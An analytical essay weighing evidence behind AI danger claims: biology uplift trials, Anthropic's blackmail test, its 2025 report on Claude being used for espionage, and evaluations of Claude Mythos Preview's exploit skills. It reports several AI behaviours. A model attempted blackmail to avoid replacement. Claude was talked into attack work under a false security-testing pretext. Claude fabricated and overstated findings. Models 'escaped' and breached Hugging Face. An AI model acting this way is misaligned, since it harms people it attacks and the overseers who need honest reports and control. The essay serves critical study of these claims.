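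Anthropic also couldn't have waited for the trial's result, which came out nine months after the release of Opus 4. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by a researcher who helped run the trial, says that such studies don't fit commercial release schedules. It advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by the large developers, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

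Other independent studies found larger effects, mainly on written or computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that AI-written protocols have proved feasible in a real laboratory, so success on paper can carry over to practice. A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

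*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that novices are the wrong people to study, because AI will help experts first and experts can do more damage. If that is right, a null result with novices provides little evidence about the worst danger. But a study of novices is still a fair test for the ASL-3 and High thresholds, since both concern people with little expertise.

### How a trial can exaggerate uplift

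Written plans are easier and safer to test than laboratory work, but a good score on paper can give a misleading idea of the danger. Suppose a plan has ten essential steps, and a writer using AI has a 63% chance of getting each one right. The plan will score 63% on average, but all ten steps will be right only about 1% of the time. If the chance per step without AI is 25%, the plan will be perfect about once in a million attempts. AI would then have improved the odds of a perfect plan roughly 10,000-fold, but only to about 1%. Anthropic acknowledges that written trials are "substantially weaker proxies" for the real world, where success also requires practical skill, materials and persistence.

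The size of the measured uplift also depends on what a model is compared with. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools people had in 2023, which captures the total danger from AI but not what a new model adds. In its 2025 trial, Opus 4 gave an uplift of 2.53 times and the older Sonnet 3.7 gave 1.53 times, so participants using Opus 4 scored only about 1.65 times as high as those using a model already on sale. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared its model Beam with a rival, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet. Participants who used Beam wrote worse plans on average for reconstructing a virus. This was evidence that releasing Beam would add little danger, but not that Beam was harmless, because Kimi K3 might already have been dangerous.

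Testers usually remove a model's safeguards as well, so the 63% doesn't describe what a customer could get from the ordinary app.

For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic asked people with doctoral-level training in biology to write a protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 points at which an error would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic reports that the 12 people who used Mythos made an average of 4.3 such errors, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Opus 4.6. The company would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. In an earlier round, people using Opus 4.5 averaged only 5.6 errors, though they had an extra day. Since Opus 4.5 appeared to beat its successor, differences of one or two errors between groups this small probably mean little. Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether Mythos passed the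 threshold for known weapons, which it now calls CB-1, and applied strong safeguards.

In a trial reported in June 2026, six teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using AI, used Mythos 5 to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. According to Anthropic, two generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which suggested that Mythos 5 had made up for the missing knowledge. If expertise made no difference, that would happen by chance about one time in five. But with only six teams, luck could also have hidden a real advantage for the specialists. The graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, instead of 16 hours, but the trial had no control group to measure this.

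Anthropic's public wording then became stronger than the wording in its system card. In an August post about Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model, Anthropic said its assessments showed the model could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". The June card had described help, based on published knowledge, that "few people could provide on demand", and reported that none of the non-expert teams had produced a plan for a biological attack without critical gaps. Unless Anthropic had newer results, the post overstated the finding. Anthropic had earlier failed to rule out a biological weapons danger, but in September it judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 did have CB-1 capabilities. It also judged that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

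### Scenarios built to provoke a behaviour

The 2025 blackmail test drew more attention than the biology results, although biology was the reason for ASL-3. The programmer Simon Willison recommended Anthropic's document to anyone looking for "enjoyable hard science fiction" (Willison, in *System Card*). The researchers had written the fictional emails to provoke blackmail, so the result doesn't show how Claude Opus 4 behaves in ordinary use.

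Such tests are worth running because they can quickly reveal behaviour that testers might wait a long time to see in ordinary use. Carmakers crash cars into walls to find out what happens in an accident, though few drivers ever hit one. If a situation like the one in the emails occurred in one of every 10 million tasks, and the model attempted blackmail in 80% of those cases, a model given 100 million tasks a day would attempt it about eight times a day. The test measures the 80% but not how often the situation occurs, so it can't show whether the blackmail would ever happen outside the laboratory.

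In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues say that research on scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal the developer didn't intend, attributes too many human traits to models, relies too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacks a strong theory of what it studies. The Stack's report that Opus tried blackmail "in order to avoid being replaced" shows how easily the first fault occurs. That explanation may be right, but the model might also have been continuing the story that the emails seemed to set up. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can keep the affair in the emails and remove the threat of replacement. If the blackmail continues at the same rate, a wish to avoid replacement can't explain it.

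AI researchers have no theory that lets them predict from one set of invented emails what a model will do in a real company. Engineers, by contrast, can use physics to predict from one crash how a car will behave at other speeds. Without such a theory, the email test supports a claim that blackmail is possible but not an estimate of how likely it is.

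## Anthropic's 2025 report on AI-run espionage and why security experts doubted it

Anthropic had designed the settings for the blackmail and biology tests. On November 13, 2025, the company reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies, and that Claude had done most of the work. A real attack is better evidence of danger than a test, if it happened as described. Many security experts doubted Anthropic's description, partly because it left out evidence that such reports usually contain.

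### What defenders expect from a threat report

A threat report describes an attack so that other organisations can protect themselves and check whether the same attacker has already broken into their systems. To do this, they need indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the addresses of the attacker's servers and the fingerprints of its files. If a bank publishes the address of a server that received its stolen data, a hospital can search its own records for connections to that address, and a match suggests that the same thieves got into the hospital. Finding no match is less informative, because attackers change servers.

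*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) cites, as an example of good practice, a warning about Chinese state espionage with detailed indicators, which the American cybersecurity agency CISA had recently published with its counterparts abroad. A security specialist who writes as djnn, quoted by The Stack, also expects a report to cover the attackers' tools, the dates and text of their phishing emails, and what defenders should do.

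Indicators help readers check the report as well as their own networks. If a company publishes the address of a supposed spy server, other investigators can look it up and object if it belongs to a harmless business. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity published indicators for a group it linked to China and believed was using language models. Volexity admitted that no single clue could prove the use of AI, and it relied on several together, including the pace of the attacks and some nonsensical decisions.

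Security experts also know that their own industry exaggerates. The BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* notes that security companies, like AI companies, are keen to say that hackers are using AI, since such claims increase interest in their products. In an earlier case, the antivirus seller John McAfee warned in 1992 that the Michelangelo virus might hit as many as 5 million computers, but later counts were in the tens of thousands at most.

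Anthropic had to retreat from an earlier security claim too. In 2024 its security chief, Jason Clinton, wrote that its Opus model could find complex software flaws with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that in Clinton's example the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience.

### What Anthropic reported

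Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the hackers GTG-1002. Anthropic noticed them in mid-September and spent ten days tracing their activity, banning their accounts and notifying the organisations affected. The hackers targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" but named none of the victims.

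The hackers used Claude Code, a tool for programmers that lets Claude run commands and operate other software. They chose the targets and built a program that gave Claude its tasks and tracked the results. Each task looked harmless on its own, and the hackers told Claude it was helping a legitimate security company test defences. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. The hackers reviewed its findings and decided when to break in, when to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

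Anthropic also admitted that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A company that only wanted to make its model look formidable would have had a reason to leave this out. But in a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic wrote that Claude "didn't always work perfectly" and mentioned only occasional errors.

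Anthropic ends the report by asking why anyone should keep developing AI that can carry out such attacks. It answers that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", and that its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the attack. It recommends that security teams try AI for detecting threats and responding to attacks. This may be good advice, but Anthropic sells the kind of product it recommends.

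In the shorter post, Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. The next day it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and noted the correction at the bottom of the post. If "multiple" means three or four, the original figure was several hundred times too high. The full report had given the slower rate from the start, so the error probably arose when someone condensed the report for a wider audience.

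### The missing indicators

The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise and nothing that defenders could act on. Murray made the same objection, and djnn added that readers could verify very little of the report.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but hadn't wanted to give them to the public. This is a reasonable answer to part of the complaint, since a large security firm can use private indicators to protect its customers. It doesn't help organisations outside those agreements, or readers who want to check Anthropic's account. The reply would have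 been more convincing if Klein had named a recipient willing to vouch for the evidence. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that the publication's requests for technical information went unanswered.

Beaumont suspected that Anthropic withheld the indicators because it would have been embarrassed if they showed that existing defences could catch the attack. He offered no evidence for this, and if Klein was telling the truth about sharing them privately, Anthropic had already risked embarrassment by giving them to some of the people best able to cause it.

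Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had intervened, and how reliable Claude's output was. A list of server addresses could have helped to confirm that somebody attacked these organisations, but it wouldn't have answered her questions. Nobody can tell from a victim's records whether a person or a model chose each command. To find out, an outsider would need to see the prompts and Claude's replies, which only Anthropic and the hackers had.

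### Ordinary tools

Beaumont also objected that the hackers had used off-the-shelf methods that defenders already knew how to detect. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that many researchers compared AI to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has been useful for decades without making attacks much more severe.

Anthropic acknowledged in its report that the hackers relied "overwhelmingly" on free, publicly available security tools, and that the custom work went into connecting these to Claude. It claimed the attack was new because a model had operated the tools in place of a staff. Klein estimated that the job would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, and said that with Claude one operator could expand his efforts dramatically. Because the tools were already public, Beaumont was right that a well-defended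 company had little new to fear from any single attempt. But that doesn't refute Klein's point, since the same operator could now make many more attempts.

Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report "marketing guff", though he accepted that AI helps hackers, calling it "a super boost" in the same post. He also complained that most organisations still have weak passwords and unpatched servers, which attackers exploit with simple scripts. This is a good argument for fixing those problems first, but a weaker one against worrying about AI, because cheaper labour makes attackers more likely to target a neglected server.

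### 80–90% of what?

Anthropic never explained exactly how it had calculated its best-known figure. The full report applies it to "tactical operations", which excludes strategy, while the shorter post applies it to "the campaign", which seems to include everything. In December, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified under oath to Congress that the figure was an estimate of how much of the work "that previously required humans" the hackers had automated (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Measuring each of these three things separately could produce three different percentages.

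The full report bases the figure on the number, speed and pattern of the requests. Several requests a second is strong evidence that people weren't typing each one, but weaker evidence of how much Claude decided for itself, because the human-written framework may have determined many of the steps.

The report also gives two examples of how long people and Claude spent on a job:

| Job | Claude | People | People's share of the time |
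|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and getting in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | About 1–14% |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | About 1–14% |

People's share of the work in these examples could have been far below the 10–20% that Anthropic attributed to them if measured by time, but it was much larger if measured by important decisions. The shorter post mentions "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", and the full report seems to count each target as a separate campaign. If all 30 targets had gone through every stage, people would have made 120 to 180 such decisions.

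None of these measures includes the preparation. Klein said that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and took a lot of human work. Suppose an operation like this one would take 400 hours of human work without Claude and 60 hours with it, a saving of 85%. If the framework took 300 hours to build, the first operation would take 360 hours in total, a saving of only 10%. But the hackers can reuse the framework, so ten such operations would take 900 hours instead of 4,000, a saving of about 78%. The benefit of the automation therefore depends heavily on how often the hackers could reuse the framework, and the report doesn't give the preparation time.

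Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the figure for another reason, asking why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90% of the time while everyone else got "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". Murray also found it suspicious that the hackers might have got more reliable work from Claude than ordinary users do. But 90% was Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. Claude could have done that share and still done much of it badly, which is close to what Anthropic described.

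Klein's account of the work humans did also helps to answer Tentler. For example, after Claude listed a target's systems, it didn't start testing them until a person reviewed the list. Some people outside the criminal world were also getting good results. CyberScoop mentions that a tool from the start-up XBOW had topped the leaderboard at HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report flaws, and that researchers at New York University had used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

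### A handful of successes

Ars Technica and Murray pointed out that the hackers failed against most of their targets. Ars Technica asked whether traditional methods might have worked better, and Murray suggested that Claude's fabrications could explain the failures.

If a handful means four, the success rate was about 13%. A rate that low may not matter much to an attacker who can easily try many targets. One operator working by hand might have time to attack three organisations and get into half of them, for an average of 1.5 successes. If the same operator used Claude to attack 30 and got into four, the success rate would fall by almost three quarters, but the number of victims would more than double. But a team of ten skilled people might have got into 15 of the 30, in which case a government that already employs such a team would do better without Claude. Anthropic had no comparison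 group, so it is impossible to tell from the low success rate whether AI helped.

### Blaming China

Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but its report didn't explain how it reached that conclusion. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who condemned "accusations made without evidence". His complaint about evidence was fair, though the denial itself isn't informative, because governments accused of spying usually deny it.

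Klein later gave CyberScoop several reasons for linking the hackers to the Chinese state. He said their infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that China's Ministry of State Security would probably have chosen the same targets. They also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence, but Anthropic didn't publish it. The working hours are much weaker evidence, because private companies keep them too and another country's spies could imitate them. Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose.

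Some experts thought a Chinese spy agency would have had better options than Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, said she would have expected it to use a private model, since an American company was likely to notice. She suggested that the hackers wanted publicity, perhaps to show Washington what they could do. A simpler explanation is that Claude was the better tool and the hackers thought they could avoid detection for long enough.

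Anthropic's wording has varied since. At the December hearing, Graham said that the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored the group. In September 2026, Anthropic attributed the operation to a "suspected state-sponsored" group. This may just be Anthropic's standard phrase, since the same report uses it for other groups, but it fits the published evidence better than Graham's statement.

### From "targeted" to "breached"

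Anthropic clearly said that the hackers targeted about 30 organizations and breached only a few, but several accounts confused the two figures. CyberScoop's article, otherwise one of the most careful, opens by saying the hackers used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations". Breaking Defense (2025) wrote that they had tricked Claude into "hacking roughly 30" targets. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) got the numbers right but attributed to Anthropic the claim that the attack was "fully automated". Anthropic had estimated that people did 10–20% of the work, and Klein said it wasn't fully automatic.

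The errors continued after the news coverage ended. Lee discussed the December hearing in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, written for SANS, which trains security professionals. Lee repeated the rate of "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic had withdrawn a month earlier, and said that all 30 targets were in the United States. Lee also wrote that people had intervened only four to six times in the entire operation, although Anthropic had given that figure for each campaign.

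When the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) invited Anthropic to testify, it accurately referred to "intrusion attempts" against about 30 targets. At the hearing, however, the Republican subcommittee chairman Josh Brecheen said the attack showed that complex campaigns could now run with "little to no human interaction". The journalists and politicians were responsible for their own mistakes, but Anthropic's wording made the last one easy to make. Its shorter post described a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention", and a busy reader could miss both the qualification and the fact that people had built the framework.

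### What later evidence changed

By 2026 many authorities had described the operation as fact, though they relied on Anthropic for the details. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques that defenders use widely, has an entry on the operation, but cites what appears to be Anthropic's own report for every technique. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at America's National Security Agency, used the report as the starting point for a talk in March 2026 and concluded that the operation had worked, according to Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026). Joyce knows how such operations run, so the fact that he found this one believable is some evidence for it. But MITRE's entry, Joyce's talk and a congressional hearing that discussed the operation are not three independent confirmations of it.

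Other companies' findings from late 2025 showed hackers using AI but gave less support to the idea of AI running whole attacks. Google reported in November 2025 that malware that used AI was still being tested by its makers and wasn't very successful. Google's finding doesn't contradict Anthropic's, since GTG-1002 mostly had Claude operate ordinary tools instead of inventing new malware. But it gave sceptics good reason to think hackers were less advanced than Anthropic's headline implied.

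Ten months later there was much more evidence that AI-run attacks were real. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and concludes that the method of GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One French-speaking activist used stolen access to Claude to attack 42 targets, including political parties and media organisations, and broke into at least 14. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Hackers also no longer had to build their own framework, because anyone could download a public one.

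These cases weaken some of the 2025 objections. Beaumont had expected existing defences to catch the attackers' tools, but in 2026 a Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild it until they didn't. Tentler had doubted that attackers could get so much useful work from a model, but in 2026 attackers with very different skills did. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers in Hunan, some of them students, also used Claude, which makes it less surprising that GTG-1002 chose an American model.

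Other objections held up. Anthropic wrote that none of the 2026 attacks depended on an entirely new technique, which is what Beaumont had said about the first one. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step. Anthropic also published indicators, including server addresses, for several of the 2026 groups, so leaving them out of the 2025 report, which annoyed Beaumont, djnn and Murray, was at least partly a choice.

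Most of this evidence still comes from Anthropic, which selected the cases and warned that they weren't typical. Anthropic cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on one of the Russian group's methods of stealing data and delivering malware. That report independently supports Anthropic's account of the method, but not necessarily its account of AI's role. The Hugging Face break-in that July is more independent evidence, because the victim reported it first. But OpenAI's escaped models carried it out without direction from human hackers, so it shows that agents could break into a real company but not how criminals or spies were using them.

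A reader in late 2026 can therefore accept that attacks of this kind happen without accepting every detail of the 2025 report. The attacks of 2026 make it more likely that GTG-1002 did roughly what Anthropic described, but they don't confirm the 80–90% figure, the number of successful break-ins or the link to the Chinese state.

The victims could confirm the break-ins, and intelligence agencies might confirm who was behind them. The percentage of the operation that Claude ran is harder to check. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught the hackers only because they were using its platform, which its staff monitor for abuse. Anthropic therefore has the best records of what Claude did, and an outside auditor would need access to them to verify the percentage.

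## Claude Mythos Preview and the outside checks on its claimed danger

Outsiders could check Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview much more thoroughly than they could check its espionage report. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, but did not put it on general sale because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over the next five months, a government institute, academics, security companies and software maintainers examined the model or its findings. Their results seem to conflict, mainly because they measured different skills, on different software, with two versions of the model.

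### What Anthropic claimed

In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic expected such models to spread soon and wanted defenders to fix their software first.

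The technical evidence came from Anthropic's own researchers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method in which the researchers put a program on a system cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability in the program. They ran many copies of the model at once, each starting from a different file. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test possible flaws, and wrote a report. Another copy then checked whether the reported flaw was real and important.

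Two comparisons with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, support the claim of a leap. Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The researchers also ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 lesser crashes and never took full control of a program, while Mythos Preview caused 595 and took full control ten times.

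The researchers also reported failures. After several thousand scans, Mythos Preview couldn't break into a Linux machine from outside, though it could give an ordinary user of the machine complete control. The 27-year-old flaw it found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for security, let an attacker crash a computer but not take it over. These results don't show that the model could take over any computer remotely, though a reader of the announcement could easily assume so.

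### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, and they introduced some of the world's largest software companies to a product those companies would later pay for. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

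Scarce computing power may also have limited the release. Mythos Preview was to cost five times as much as an Opus model, which suggests it was expensive to run. Anthropic may therefore have given up less by withholding it than it seemed. In its announcement, Anthropic gave only the lack of strong enough safeguards as a reason.

Anthropic withheld details of over 99% of the flaws because nobody had fixed them yet. As a partial substitute for proof, its researchers published hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a document. If Anthropic later releases a report that matches a fingerprint, readers can tell that the company already had it in April. But a hash doesn't show whether the flaw is real or serious, so readers had to wait to find out.

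The most important missing figure was the false-alarm rate. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had shown the public "a highlight reel". Professional reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but outsiders didn't know how often the model had flagged sound code. Anthropic had also sent reviewers the most severe findings first, so the 198 weren't a random sample. Carlini and colleagues projected thousands of severe flaws if these results held for the remaining findings. In its announcement, Anthropic stated the thousands as fact, without that condition.

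Schneier and Lie mistakenly exaggerated the danger when they wrote that Mythos Preview had turned flaws it found in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, and 181 is the number of successful attempts, many of which may have used the same flaw.

### Attacks on an undefended network

AISI, the UK government institute, began with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small system to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then tested the model on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average,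 compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The network was easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, which included industrial equipment.

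Three weeks after the launch, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. However, AISI's first Mythos Preview result came from an early version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 now finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, identifies the newer version as the one Anthropic's partners had been using since April. AISI's first result therefore understated what the partners' model could do.

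Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. If two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as 6 to 3 would appear by chance more than a third of the time.

### Two old flaws and how much help the models had

AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing software flaws, argued that much cheaper models could do a large part of the same work. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes giving eight models, most of them small, the faulty code behind two of Anthropic's best-known examples.

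The easier flaw was in FreeBSD, another operating system. Its code copies up to 400 bytes from an incoming message into a space with only 96 bytes left, so an attacker can overwrite the memory next to it. All eight models detected this flaw.

The OpenBSD flaw is much subtler. When two computers exchange data, the sender keeps a list of gaps, the pieces that the receiver hasn't confirmed. One kind of confirmation makes OpenBSD delete the only gap on the list and then attach a new gap to the deleted one, which crashes the machine. To trigger this, the confirmation must start at a number that OpenBSD treats as both below one value and above a higher one. An attacker could send such a number because the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and OpenBSD didn't check that the starting number was in the valid range. A number about two billion away, halfway round the clock, would count as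 both lower and higher. Only one of the eight models explained all this, although the prompt had told them to consider wraparound.

At a reader's suggestion, AISLE also gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. The models wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. If a program has 10,000 functions (small units of code) and only one is flawed, a model that always flags the flawed function but also flags 5% of the sound ones will produce about 500 false reports. Someone then has to separate the real report from the false ones. AISLE's models did not face this problem because AISLE had chosen the function for them.

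Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave models less help. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models each had eight attempts at each flaw, first with the whole file and then with only the faulty function. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, from another security company, Vidoc Security, a model divided the file into chunks, and separate copies of it examined one chunk each. The table shows the results for the two models that both companies tested. For whole files, it counts only a model's main finding.

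| Tester and model | What the model examined | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, Opus 4.6 | Whole file | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Semgrep, GPT-5.4 | Whole file | 2 of 8, in part | 0 of 8 |
| Semgrep, Opus 4.6 | Faulty function only | 8 of 8, in part | 1 of 8 in full, 7 in part |
| Semgrep, GPT-5.4 | Faulty function only | 8 of 8, in part | 8 of 8, in part |
| Vidoc Security, Opus 4.6 | File in chunks | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
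| Vidoc Security, GPT-5.4 | File in chunks | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw every time it had to read the whole file at once, but found it every time it worked through the file in pieces. Most of the disagreement between these companies therefore comes from how they organised the work. Vidoc's method is reasonable, since Anthropic also divided its search among many copies of the model. But Vidoc chose a file it knew contained a flaw, and its models fell short on two other examples, in FFmpeg (a video program) and wolfSSL (an encryption library).

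Niels Provos added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998, which gave him an unusual reason to try. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), he describes using his own free system to examine that code with Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Anthropic model. Sonnet identified the flaw but couldn't demonstrate it. With some steering from Provos, Opus 4.6 then crashed a real copy of OpenBSD. His system later used GLM 5.1, a Chinese model with open weights, to find an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used software library, without Provos knowing beforehand that the flaw was there.

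The fairest comparison would give an older model all of OpenBSD and the same budget as Mythos Preview, which made about a thousand runs for under $20,000. AISLE's *System Over Model* came closest, with small models scanning an entire codebase without hints about where to look. They found the FreeBSD flaw, but AISLE didn't claim to have found the OpenBSD one.

By June, Schneier had become much more critical. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. He had earlier cited tests by AISLE, a company he reportedly advises. That role doesn't make him wrong, but his claim was stronger than AISLE's evidence. Fort had acknowledged that the tests didn't show open models finding and weaponizing a flaw on their own.

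### From a flaw to an exploit

AISLE's test shows how much the skills of finding a flaw and building an exploit for it can differ. An attacker needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions to take full control of a FreeBSD machine, but the flaw left room for about 300. Mythos Preview split the instructions across several messages. When AISLE described the space problem to the models it tested, none produced this solution. Several produced other workarounds, but AISLE didn't test whether those would work.

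*ExploitBench* (2026) measures this skill directly. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built it from 41 repaired flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model receives a vulnerable version of V8 together with the repair, and has 300 turns to build an exploit. Software then checks which of 16 stages the model reached. At the last stage, the exploit can run any code the attacker chooses. Mythos Preview reached the last stage in 16 to 18 of the 41 cases, depending on the set-up, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5.

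*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws from V8, Linux and other programs. With a two-hour limit per task and some of the usual defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw 157 times, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Academics led both projects, but neither was completely independent of Anthropic, which supported the development of both benchmarks and ran its own models on them. For ExploitBench, Anthropic gave the full transcripts to the academics, who verified the results, so a false score would have been hard to hide.

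Lee also said that he and another expert had once discussed a way to make a particular exploit reliable but dismissed it as too complicated. He said Mythos Preview carried it out, though nobody had published the technique.

Anthropic invited XBOW, which sells automated break-in tests of live websites, to try Mythos Preview early. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes running models on old versions of open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer of these vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6 did, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. This is some of the best evidence that it was better at finding flaws as well as exploiting them. But it was expensive, and XBOW judged that giving GPT-5.5 more time was often better value. Mythos Preview also tended to overstate the practical importance of what it found. XBOW concluded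 that a model needs access to the live site to confirm its suspicions. XBOW sells this kind of testing, but its results did support the conclusion.

Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security firms also got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and separated exploitable flaws from noise.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the recent trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons made the two models look equal because they used the weaker version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

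### One flaw in curl and 271 in Firefox

The most embarrassing result for Anthropic came from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, never received the access he had signed up for, but someone else ran Mythos Preview on curl and sent him the report. Stenberg writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. His team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation describes, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", though he also praised the report's descriptions of about 20 other bugs, hardly any of which were false alarms.

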